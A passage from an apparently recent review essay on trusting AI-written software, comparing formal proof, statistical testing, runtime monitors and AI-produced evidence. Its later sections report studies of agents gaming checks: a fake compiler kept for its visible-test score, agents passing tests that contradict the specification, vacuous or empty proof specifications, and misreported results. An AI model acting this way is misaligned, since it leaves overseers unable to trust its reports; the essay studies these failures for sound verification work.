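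The disproof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura explains in a post-mortem, excerpted by skybrian, that this took two unrelated bugs. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an old version of nanoda failed to check a name inside it. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The underlying theory was sound, and both bugs were programming mistakes. The Lean (2026) notes for the corrected version advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers.

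Such bugs used to seem rare. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. On 22 July 2026, the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1 announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 10 August, the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 listed five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Two of the five could defeat the recommended checking tool unless the user also ran an external checker. Version 4.33.0 still contained another soundness bug, which Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* now uses to test proof checkers.

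Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening." De Moura's reason was that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

These kernel bugs required a carefully constructed false proof, so they matter most when the producer has a reason to cheat. Brossard points out that if Lean proofs had served as certification evidence for aircraft software, engineers would have had to check them again with a corrected kernel. A verifier can also accept an incorrect program by accident. Two of the three faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools could cause this, one when the installed libraries were incompatible and the other when the process received a signal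 from the operating system.

### An older objection

Computer scientists debated the limits of proof long before AI could write proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) observed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another and using the result elsewhere. They expected nobody to do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. They also argued that because people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, some step between the two must be informal.

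Proof checkers address the complaint about tedium well, because a machine can check millions of lines without becoming less accurate. They do not address the point about the informal step, and people still have to read the theorem, as Buzzard asks. Lipton's own blog later reported CompCert's success. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues' conclusion that proof had brought CompCert's users real benefits.

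The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can support claims about how it will behave. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that he had misunderstood the aims of verification. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, took the distinction between a system and its model more seriously, but treated it as a feature of applied mathematics in general. Engineers also rely on a model when they calculate the strength of a bridge, and they still do the calculation but check the materials as well.

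### The defenders' answer

Advocates of proof can accept all three gaps and reply that the alternatives have them too. Someone has to decide a test's expected result and a protocol's rules. If the hospital's analysts forgot about newborns in the specification, they would probably forget about them in the tests too.

Shashank's work on code supports this reply. Three models each wrote a program and tests for ten tasks, and all 30 programs passed their own tests while violating the request. Every request contained a deliberate contradiction, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary AI-written code is wrong. The models mentioned the contradiction in 25 of their 30 summaries, but the tests didn't reveal it because each model had chosen a way to settle it and written tests that matched. In nine of the ten tasks all three models made the same choice, so comparing their programs would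 not have exposed the contradiction either.

The defenders' other argument is that proof leaves fewer places for errors to hide. The searches by Fonseca and colleagues, by Yang and colleagues and by the agent that tested lean-zip all point this way:

| Software | Search | Faults in the proved part | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | More than eight months of code review and testing | None in the protocols | 11 in or around the connecting code, 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications |
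| CompCert | About six years of processor time | No wrong code from the middle stages | 6 in the front end, 2 from the processor model, a handful of crashes |
| lean-zip | About 105.8 million runs | No memory errors | 1 in the Lean runtime, 1 in the archive reader |

By contrast, Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every unproved compiler they tested. Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature distributed systems without proofs had many errors in their protocols, the part that is hardest to get right. They also found that the faulty connecting code and specifications in the proved systems amounted to only a few hundred lines, which made targeted testing practical. The testing tools they built for those areas could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

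A proof also remains useful when the code changes. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, the resulting code compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust. If a rewrite had broken the main theorem, the proof would have failed.

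### How far the answer goes

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the gaps make proof pointless, but a weaker case for relying on proof alone, because tests and proofs have different weaknesses. As the National Research Council noted, tests also exercise the parts of a system that a proof only makes assumptions about. If engineers send thousands of pairs of simultaneous requests through both of the hospital's servers, they may find a duplicate that the proof excluded by assumption.

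Concrete examples can also be easier to judge than general rules. A shop manager may approve a formula for the gift card without seeing what it implies, but can easily say whether the card should accept $495.01. Shashank's system turns each disagreement between formal versions into such an example for a person to decide. A formal specification is still valuable because a solver can search it for the cases where the choice between versions matters.

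The evidence that proof confines errors is also limited. It comes from testing, which can miss faults, and from only a few systems, three of them research prototypes. The lean-zip search targeted mainly crashes and memory errors, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of mistake. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply to Fonseca and colleagues, Jones (2017) objects that they compared proved systems with unproved ones in general. He argues that a fair comparison would give proof and other techniques the same resources and see which produced the more reliable software. None of these studies did that, so they show that proof works well where engineers apply it, but not that it is always the best use of their time.

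Even so, the most demanding advocates have reason to keep asking for proofs. If the hospital has a proof that covers every order of lookups and inserts, its engineers can stop searching for a rare sequence that the code mishandles and concentrate on whether the database enforces its constraint. They still cannot do what Kleppmann hopes for and read only the specification, because somebody has to ask the maternity ward how it registers babies and try the service on both servers at once.

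## How much confidence tests and monitors can give without proof

He and Yu's theorem that every accepted program is admissible assumes a sound validator, one that never accepts a program that breaks a rule. A validator that only tests a sample of inputs cannot meet this condition. Suppose an AI agent writes an account service that creates a duplicate for one request in 10,000. If the validator tries 5,000 randomly chosen requests, the number in He and Yu's sample record, the chance that they all pass is:

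**(1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61**

This validator would accept the faulty service more often than reject it. More tests would lower the chance of a wrong decision, but only testing every input would reduce that chance to zero.

The theorem therefore applies to formal proof, exhaustive checking and limits enforced from outside the program. Exhaustive checking works for very small problems. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer testing a million a second can try in 72 minutes. For a function of two such numbers, the same computer would need about 585,000 years. The account service is even harder to check, because its replies also depend on the stored records and the order in which requests arrive.

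Sampling can still support a weaker claim, which is a limit on how often an accepted program is likely to fail.

### What a run of passed tests shows

Let p be the probability that a program fails on a request drawn at random from real use. If the test requests are independent of one another, the program passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n tests pass, a large p becomes hard to believe, because it would have made that result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

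**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 5,000 tests, it is 0.0006. A hospital that registers 1,000 patients a day could still have about four failures a week, even if the tests matched its real requests.

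The table shows how much evidence other limits need, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Limit on failures | Evidence without a failure | Time for one computer or one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 requests | 3,000 tests | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 30,000 tests | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 requests | 3 million tests | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 hours of operation | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

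For modest targets, sampling takes little effort and gives a definite number. But the 95% confidence level applies to testing a single program, and an AI agent may propose many. Suppose an agent submits 20 candidates that all fail at exactly the rate the tests are meant to exclude, and the validator draws new tests for each. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. He and Yu's process allows this, because the generator can keep trying until a program passes. The team can correct for this by counting the attempts and testing each candidate more. With 20 candidates, about 60,000 tests for each would bring the overall chance back to 5%.

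The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Tests that use randomly generated identifiers will seldom reproduce a maternity ward's practice of registering babies under their mothers' numbers. Requests recorded from the hospital's old system would be more realistic, although staff may use a new system differently.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing safety-critical software, sets out strict conditions for relying on past operation. The software version must stay exactly the same, the conditions of use must match the intended ones, and somebody must detect every failure. A service that returns the wrong patient's record without an error message could fail for months and still appear to have a perfect history of operation.

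According to the chapter, it takes nearly 500,000 hours without a failure under these conditions to be 99% confident of reaching 100,000 hours between failures, the lowest reliability level that IEC 61508 recognises for critical hardware. The chapter also rejects accepting slightly different conditions in return for slightly less confidence, because a small change in a program's inputs can lead to completely different behaviour. The same reasoning applies to changes in the code. If an agent rewrites the account service every week, the service never accumulates more than a week of operating evidence, and the team has to rely on tests that it can rerun quickly.

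### When an attacker chooses the input

The 3/n limit applies to the average failure probability over ordinary requests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses requests to cause a failure. Suppose the account service fails for one identifier out of a trillion. Tests based on real use will almost certainly miss it, and the hospital's staff will probably never type it. But an attacker who finds it by reading the code can send it every time, so the failure probability for the attacker's requests is 1.

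Thirty million tests drawn from normal use would be no more help than 30,000 in catching a failure caused by an input that normal use doesn't produce. The malformed archive that crashed lean-zip was such an input. The problems that He and Yu say may appear only after release also include inputs that exploit untested assumptions.

Fuzzing can find some of these inputs, but an unsuccessful search can't show how often the program would fail against an attacker who searches differently. If somebody has a reason to break a rule, the hospital needs a method that covers every input or a limit that holds whatever the program does. The possibility of a deliberate attack is a stronger reason to demand proof than the rarity of ordinary failures.

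### Why tests cannot confirm very low failure rates

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to about 34 years, but hardly anyone could afford that many realistic copies of an aircraft's control system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for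 1.14 million years on average before failing.

One possible way around the problem is to measure how much a program improves as engineers fix the faults that tests reveal, then predict how reliable it will become. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

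Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more slowly over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it brings less benefit. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

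Several teams can also write the same program and let the versions vote, but this helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. If each of three versions failed independently once in a million runs, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. A team that asks several AI agents for separate versions should expect the same problem, especially since Shashank's models often settled an ambiguous request in the same way.

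Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month, and each takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their requirement. They warn that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, which would lengthen the test.

### What earlier evidence can add

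Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no useful information and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is:

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 1% chance of running for another 100,000. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the program could be more confident. But to expect a million hours without failure after testing for only 1,000, the observer would essentially need to have believed this before the test began.

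The developer's record is one possible source of prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success in the next is:

**(n + 1) / (n + 2)**

An AI agent with 98 successes out of 98 would have a 99% chance of succeeding again. This is impressive for ordinary work, but a 1% chance of missing the target is far too high if the target is one failure in a billion hours. This estimate also assumes that the new task resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are, and a new version of the underlying model would make the comparison even harder. They calculated that combining a good record with a successful test helps, but not dramatically.

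Their argument concerns extreme requirements, so measurement may still be useful elsewhere. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where such numbers are available.

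The hospital can compare the failure rate with the harm a failure would cause. At 1,000 registrations a day, one failure in 10,000 means one every ten days. That might be acceptable for wrongly refused registrations, but not for mixed-up records. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

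### Adding a simple channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) work out how much confidence such a pair can justify.

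Call the complicated system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have shut the reactor down.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
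3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one particular demand therefore gives no further information about B.
4. The two probabilities can then be multiplied:

**P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B**

Multiplying the failure probabilities would be wrong for two ordinary channels that both fail occasionally. If one fails, the demand is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too. The argument avoids this problem by using the probability that B has any fault, rather than the probability that B fails on a given demand.

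In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and both channels may suffer from the same mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the two channels, the limit becomes:

**C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B**

In the example, C is one in 100,000, P_A is one in 1,000 and P_B is one in 100. Adding C to the product of P_A and P_B gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. If better evidence reduced both P_A and P_B to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000 because of C. Past a certain point, re-examining what the channels have in common is more useful than adding tests and proofs about the channels.

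Littlewood and Rushby estimate that tests drawn from real use can support the figure for A down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. Formal proof can support the figure for B, its probability of imperfection. They consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. This is the weakest part of the method, because an assessor cannot count imperfect channels the way a tester counts failures.

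The hospital could use the same design to prevent duplicates. The AI-written service is channel A, and the uniqueness constraint in the database is channel B. Suppose tests show that the service tries to insert a duplicate for at most one request in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the constraint is missing or faulty at no more than one in 100. Unless a common cause makes both channels fail, duplicates should then affect at most one request in a million. The rule about newborns is a common cause, because the service and the constraint both treat the mother's number as the baby's.

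Against an attacker, the hospital has to assume that the service will fail every time, so it can rely only on the one-in-100 figure for the constraint. The constraint is also just a few lines of database configuration, which are much easier to prove or inspect than the whole service, so it makes sense for engineers to put most of their proof effort there.

### What can be enforced while the program runs

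A uniqueness constraint prevents duplicates even if the service tries to create them. The operating system, the database or a gateway that passes requests and replies can similarly enforce some of the account service's other protocol rules.

| Rule | What an outside layer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| No outbound network access | Refuse every connection | Complete any work that needed the connection |
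| At most one database write per request | Refuse the second write and undo the first | Tell which write the user needed |
| Replies match the schema | Replace a malformed reply with an error | Notice every reply that is well formed but wrong |
| Replies arrive within a set time | Stop waiting and return an error | Produce the right answer in time |
| A new patient gets a record | Report that no record appeared | Create the right record without doing the service's job |

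An outside monitor can enforce a rule if it can detect a forbidden action and stop it before it takes effect, as it can with a file write. It can't enforce a response deadline this way, because the violation is the absence of an answer, which the monitor can confirm only once the deadline has passed. The monitor can return an error early, but that doesn't give the nurse the patient record.

*Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Kästner, 2015) recommends choosing predictable hardware for systems that must meet deadlines and proving in advance how long the program can take. Kästner says this is possible even on complex single-core processors, though not on all hardware. He works for a company that sells tools for such proofs, but *The Use of Formal Methods* also lists this kind of timing analysis among the methods mature enough for industry. An account service that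 waits for a database over a shared network would be much harder to analyse.

Enforcement is different from observing good behaviour in a trial, because a program that makes no forbidden connections during the trial could still make one a month later. If the operating system permanently blocks all such connections, the evidence about the program hardly matters. The guarantee then covers the program together with the block, and holds only if the block is correct and the program cannot switch it off.

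This is the best case for admitting code without proving it. The hospital can prevent a program nobody has read from contacting an advertising company, no matter who or what wrote the program. But a program that keeps attempting forbidden actions is still useless, even if the monitor blocks every one. As Littlewood and Rushby put it, a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so some larger system has to cope with the loss. A hospital can cope for an hour by registering patients on paper, but an aircraft cannot go that long without its flight controls.

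Monitors can also raise false alarms, and efforts to avoid them can make real alarms useless. Littlewood and Rushby describe a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 in which two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the aircraft used the one that seemed healthier. That computer produced the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them.

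A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to avoid false alarms. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

They conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the safety of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank, instead of one component's detailed requirements, which may themselves be wrong. For the hospital, a useful monitor might flag patient records that share a name and date of birth but have different identifiers. It would produce some false alarms, but it could find duplicates that the account service's own rules allow.

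### Checking small cases completely

Bounded model checking, which covers every run up to a fixed size, lies between sampling and full proof. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI-generated code. A language model turns a request into a list of properties, a C program and assertions (conditions that should hold at particular points in the program). The model then reduces the constants that control the program's loops so that no loop runs more than five times. Bounded model checkers try to verify each assertion for every run of this smaller program.

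If an assertion doesn't hold by itself, the tool tries again while assuming the earlier assertions, and records which of them the result depends on. It then adds the verified facts to the original program as comments in ordinary language. Nobody has to write a specification, and the tool delivers the program even if some assertions remain unverified.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 17 tasks, from sorting numbers to solving sudoku puzzles. The model wrote 514 assertions, of which the checkers verified 474 outright and five more under assumptions. Fourteen of the remaining 35 came from one program, where the checkers reported false errors because they modelled some operations too loosely. Verification took between 2.4 seconds and about 35 minutes per program. This is far less effort than a complete formal proof normally takes.

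The checkers' guarantees apply to the reduced program, not the one the user receives. In one task, the program must sort up to 100 numbers. The check would miss a fault that appears only with 50 numbers, although a few random tests with long lists might reveal it immediately. The checkers can find a fault that depends on one rare value in a short list, which random tests would probably miss. Using both methods would take little effort and cover more than either alone.

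The assertions can also be weaker than the properties they are supposed to express. In the sorting example, the assertion meant to show that the program counts its swaps correctly compares two variables immediately after the program has copied one into the other, so it would hold even if the count were wrong. Another assertion requires the final list to be in order, but a program that replaced every number with zero would satisfy that too. A high share of verified assertions is therefore weak evidence of the code's quality unless somebody checks what the assertions mean.

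Wu and colleagues also tested whether the comments help people understand a program. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions and gave each one to at least 20 online workers who saw the comments and at least 20 who didn't, for 400 completed tasks in all. Accuracy was higher with the comments on eight of the ten questions. On one question, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

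Each question was about a fact stated in one of the comments, so the comments had an obvious advantage. The participants were crowdworkers with information technology qualifications on the platform, not necessarily professional programmers, and they did not have to find any faults. The study suggests that people will read and use verified comments, but it did not test whether a reviewer who trusts them would overlook a fault outside the cases the tool had checked.

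## Whether evidence produced by AI agents can be relied on

An AI agent can write the account service, its specification and its tests, run the tests, and report that the service is ready. If the hospital's staff read only the report, they rely on evidence from the system whose work they need to check.

Sion and April describe three ways evidence produced by AI agents can mislead people, only one of which resembles cheating. First, passing the tests can become the goal. An agent that works until its tests pass will stop at any program that passes them, and far more programs pass a finite set of tests than meet the specification.

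The code and the tests can also be based on the same misreading, as happened when Shashank's models wrote both for contradictory requests. Even an agent that reads the specification correctly and writes correct code may test only the cases it thought of. The service then works, but a later change could break an untested part without any test failing.

### The evaluation gap

To measure how far passing tests overstate a program's quality, researchers keep some tests hidden from the agent that builds it. Both sets of tests come from the same specification, and the difference between the results is the evaluation gap:

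**evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests**

If a program passes every visible test and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap between the two pass rates is 30 percentage points. A gap of zero is less informative, because whoever wrote the hidden tests may have misread the specification in the same way as the builder.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between visible and hidden test scores on 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checked one feature, while the hidden tests combined features as a real user would, without adding requirements. Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Near the top of the range, the gap grew by about 27 points for each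 tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits were rare and much of the gap came from unfinished work. In one database task, the agent built each type of query separately and passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts did not work together. That is still a serious failure for anyone who relied on the visible tests.

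One of the rare exploits shows the risk of selecting programs by their test results. An agent produced a fake compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Adding more visible tests does not reliably solve this. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that gaming is inevitable when training continues long enough against an imperfect check. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this. Longer searches did not remove the gap, but stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

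### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated deliberate circumvention in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written specification and telling agents to follow the specification. An agent could therefore pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks in realistic software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short problems.

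These models are more than a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The more useful finding is how much the working conditions mattered:

- On another set of short problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test, instead of a looser instruction, cut its rate from 92% to 1%. The same change cut the rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%.
- In software projects, letting an agent stop and flag a problem for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
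- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without changing them restored their legitimate performance and prevented some of the cheating.

A hospital can adopt the first two measures at almost no cost. An agent should have an acceptable way to report a test that conflicts with the specification.

### Programs admitted on their own tests

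A simple admission rule is to keep a program if it passes tests that the same model wrote along with it. Usami, Hara and colleagues audited such a rule on two separate sets of 32 small tasks (*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, 2026). Two models each made 128 attempts at each set, and the audit compared the rule's results with those of a much larger independent test suite.

In each batch of 128 programs, the rule admitted 80 to 107, of which four to nine (about 5% to 8%) failed the independent suite. It also excluded 14 to 43 programs that passed it. Some of the failures are debatable, since one task depended on whether 3.0 counts as an integer.

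Many of the exclusions depended on the execution contract, the arrangement under which a program and its tests run together, and not on the program's behaviour. One model's tests often tried to load the program under a module name the instructions had not specified. When Usami and colleagues supplied the missing names, the rule admitted 20 more correct programs by that model in the first set and 14 in the second, along with one that failed the independent suite.

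They also looked at the 54 programs in the first set that had passed the independent suite but failed their own tests. When they replaced each program with a reference solution, the tests still failed in 53 of the 54 cases. Some of the tests were wrong. One expected 213 instead of the correct answer, 131, because the model had counted a capital R that wasn't in the text.

A wrong test can do more harm than just rejecting correct code. If the builder treats every failed test as a fault in the code, it may break a correct program to pass the wrong test.

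### A verifier that starts afresh

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds more than the builder does. They registered two hypotheses before the main experiment. The experiment used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first service themselves, and two AI models that were not under study wrote the others. Each service had ten written requirements, visible tests of normal use, and hidden tests.

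The services also came with 46 planted faults in total. Each was a small edit that made a correct program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its valid tests failed on the faulty program.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier then wrote separate tests without access to the builder's conversation or tests. The table shows the average detection rate over the five runs and how many of the 15 finished programs a release gate would have blocked. All 15 programs were correct, so every block was a mistake.

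| Who wrote the tests | What the tests were based on | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after a repair to the test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 13 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
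| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The main comparison was between the builder and the same-model verifier that read the specification before the code. The verifier detected 11 of the faults more often, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on 34. If they were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be:

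**2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006**

The p-value remains 0.006 after a correction for testing two hypotheses. But the faults are not fully independent, because the same tests had to catch several faults in each service. The advantage was also uneven. On the equipment-loan service, the builder and all the same-model verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

The verifier also had help that the builder lacked. After reading the code, it received up to six altered versions of the program that its tests had missed, and it could add tests to catch them. The experiment shows that an extra round of checking by a fresh verifier is useful, but not how much of the benefit came from the fresh context. The verifier that saw only the specification detected more than the builder even without this help, but neither registered hypothesis covered that comparison.

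The builder's programs passed all the hidden tests, and it had neither gamed the tests nor misread the specification, so there was no evaluation gap. But its own tests did not cover everything its code got right. For example, one planted fault made the payment service recognise a repeated request only within the same login session. The builder's code had avoided this mistake, but its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances to catch them. The verifier caught them six times.

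### Another provider's model and the release gate

GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder. In the registered comparison of the two verifiers, the same-model verifier detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 detected none more often (corrected p = 0.0005). Sion and April tested only one pair of models, so they could not tell whether the provider or the model's ability caused the difference.

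The result is also only weak evidence against using different models. A model from a second provider should help most when the builder has misread the request, because models from one family may make the same mistake, as Shashank's did with the gift card. The builder misread nothing in this experiment, so the experiment could not show that benefit.

The mistaken blocks came mostly from a bug in Sion and April's test software. The software ran every test without arguments, so any test that needed them failed on every program. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. After they fixed it and rescored the same tests, the gate for the most successful verifier still blocked eight of the 15 correct programs.

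After every invalid test was removed, two blocks remained. Both came from tests that required a service to accept passwords containing characters it could not encode. The specification left open whether it had to. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release.

In one run, the tests failed because the software called them without their arguments. The builder correctly explained this and left its program unchanged. This is a good reason to let a builder dispute a failed test and to show the dispute to the person deciding on release. The experiment cannot show how often the gate would stop a bad program, because the builder never produced one.

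### What agents report about their work

Even good tests do not help if an agent misreports the results. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line tool that Claude models wrote entirely, including the tests. Of the 105 times Claude generated code and a full record survived, 15 (14.3%) introduced an error that the AI-written tests later exposed. Four errors were in the program, eight were in the tests, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change. The tests were clearly useful, although this count omits any errors they missed.

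Leith then had two AI models check about 3,900 statements from Claude's replies against the code and the project's records. About 94% of simple factual claims were right, as were around 90% of explanations of how the code worked and diagnoses of what had gone wrong. Between 22% and 23% of replies contained at least one error. Proposed fixes scored 79%, but that figure counts proposals the user declined as failures. Excluding those proposals, it was about 93%.

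Some of Claude's errors contradicted evidence it had just produced. It wrote that certain functions ran "millions of times" half a minute after counting fewer than 300,000 calls to each. A person checked 400 of the AI models' verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them, but a single project cannot establish a general error rate. The errors are still enough reason for a hospital to have its testing tools record results directly instead of relying on an agent's summary.

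### Why proof does not remove the problem

Proof solves part of this problem. An agent cannot get an invalid proof accepted unless the checker has a bug, but it can prove a true statement that requires almost nothing of the program.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a training task whose specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same non-negative number could earn full marks. Training can also encourage a model to write empty specifications, because an empty specification that passes can score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, therefore gives empty ones no reward.

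Let R be the set of all pairs of inputs and outputs that the user's request allows, and F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if both of these hold:

**F ⊆ R and R ⊆ F**

If the first condition fails, the specification allows some wrong answers, so a faulty program can have a valid proof. If the second fails, the specification forbids some right answers, so a correct program may have no proof. A proof checker cannot test either condition because it has access only to F.

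Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a program can be "verified" when little has been proved about it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier method for writing small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a condition defined in the specification.

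The examples in the method's prompt had no postconditions either, so the model may just have copied their form. The 94.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model writes specifications when asked. But it does show that the acceptance rate alone is almost useless as evidence of correct behaviour.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires every component's postconditions to refer to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The cause could be weak specifications, errors in translating the programs into Rust, or errors in the tests. On the second set, they also checked the specifications of verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 41% of these specifications passed all the checks, so even correct code often had an inadequate specification.

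### Specifications that follow the code's mistakes

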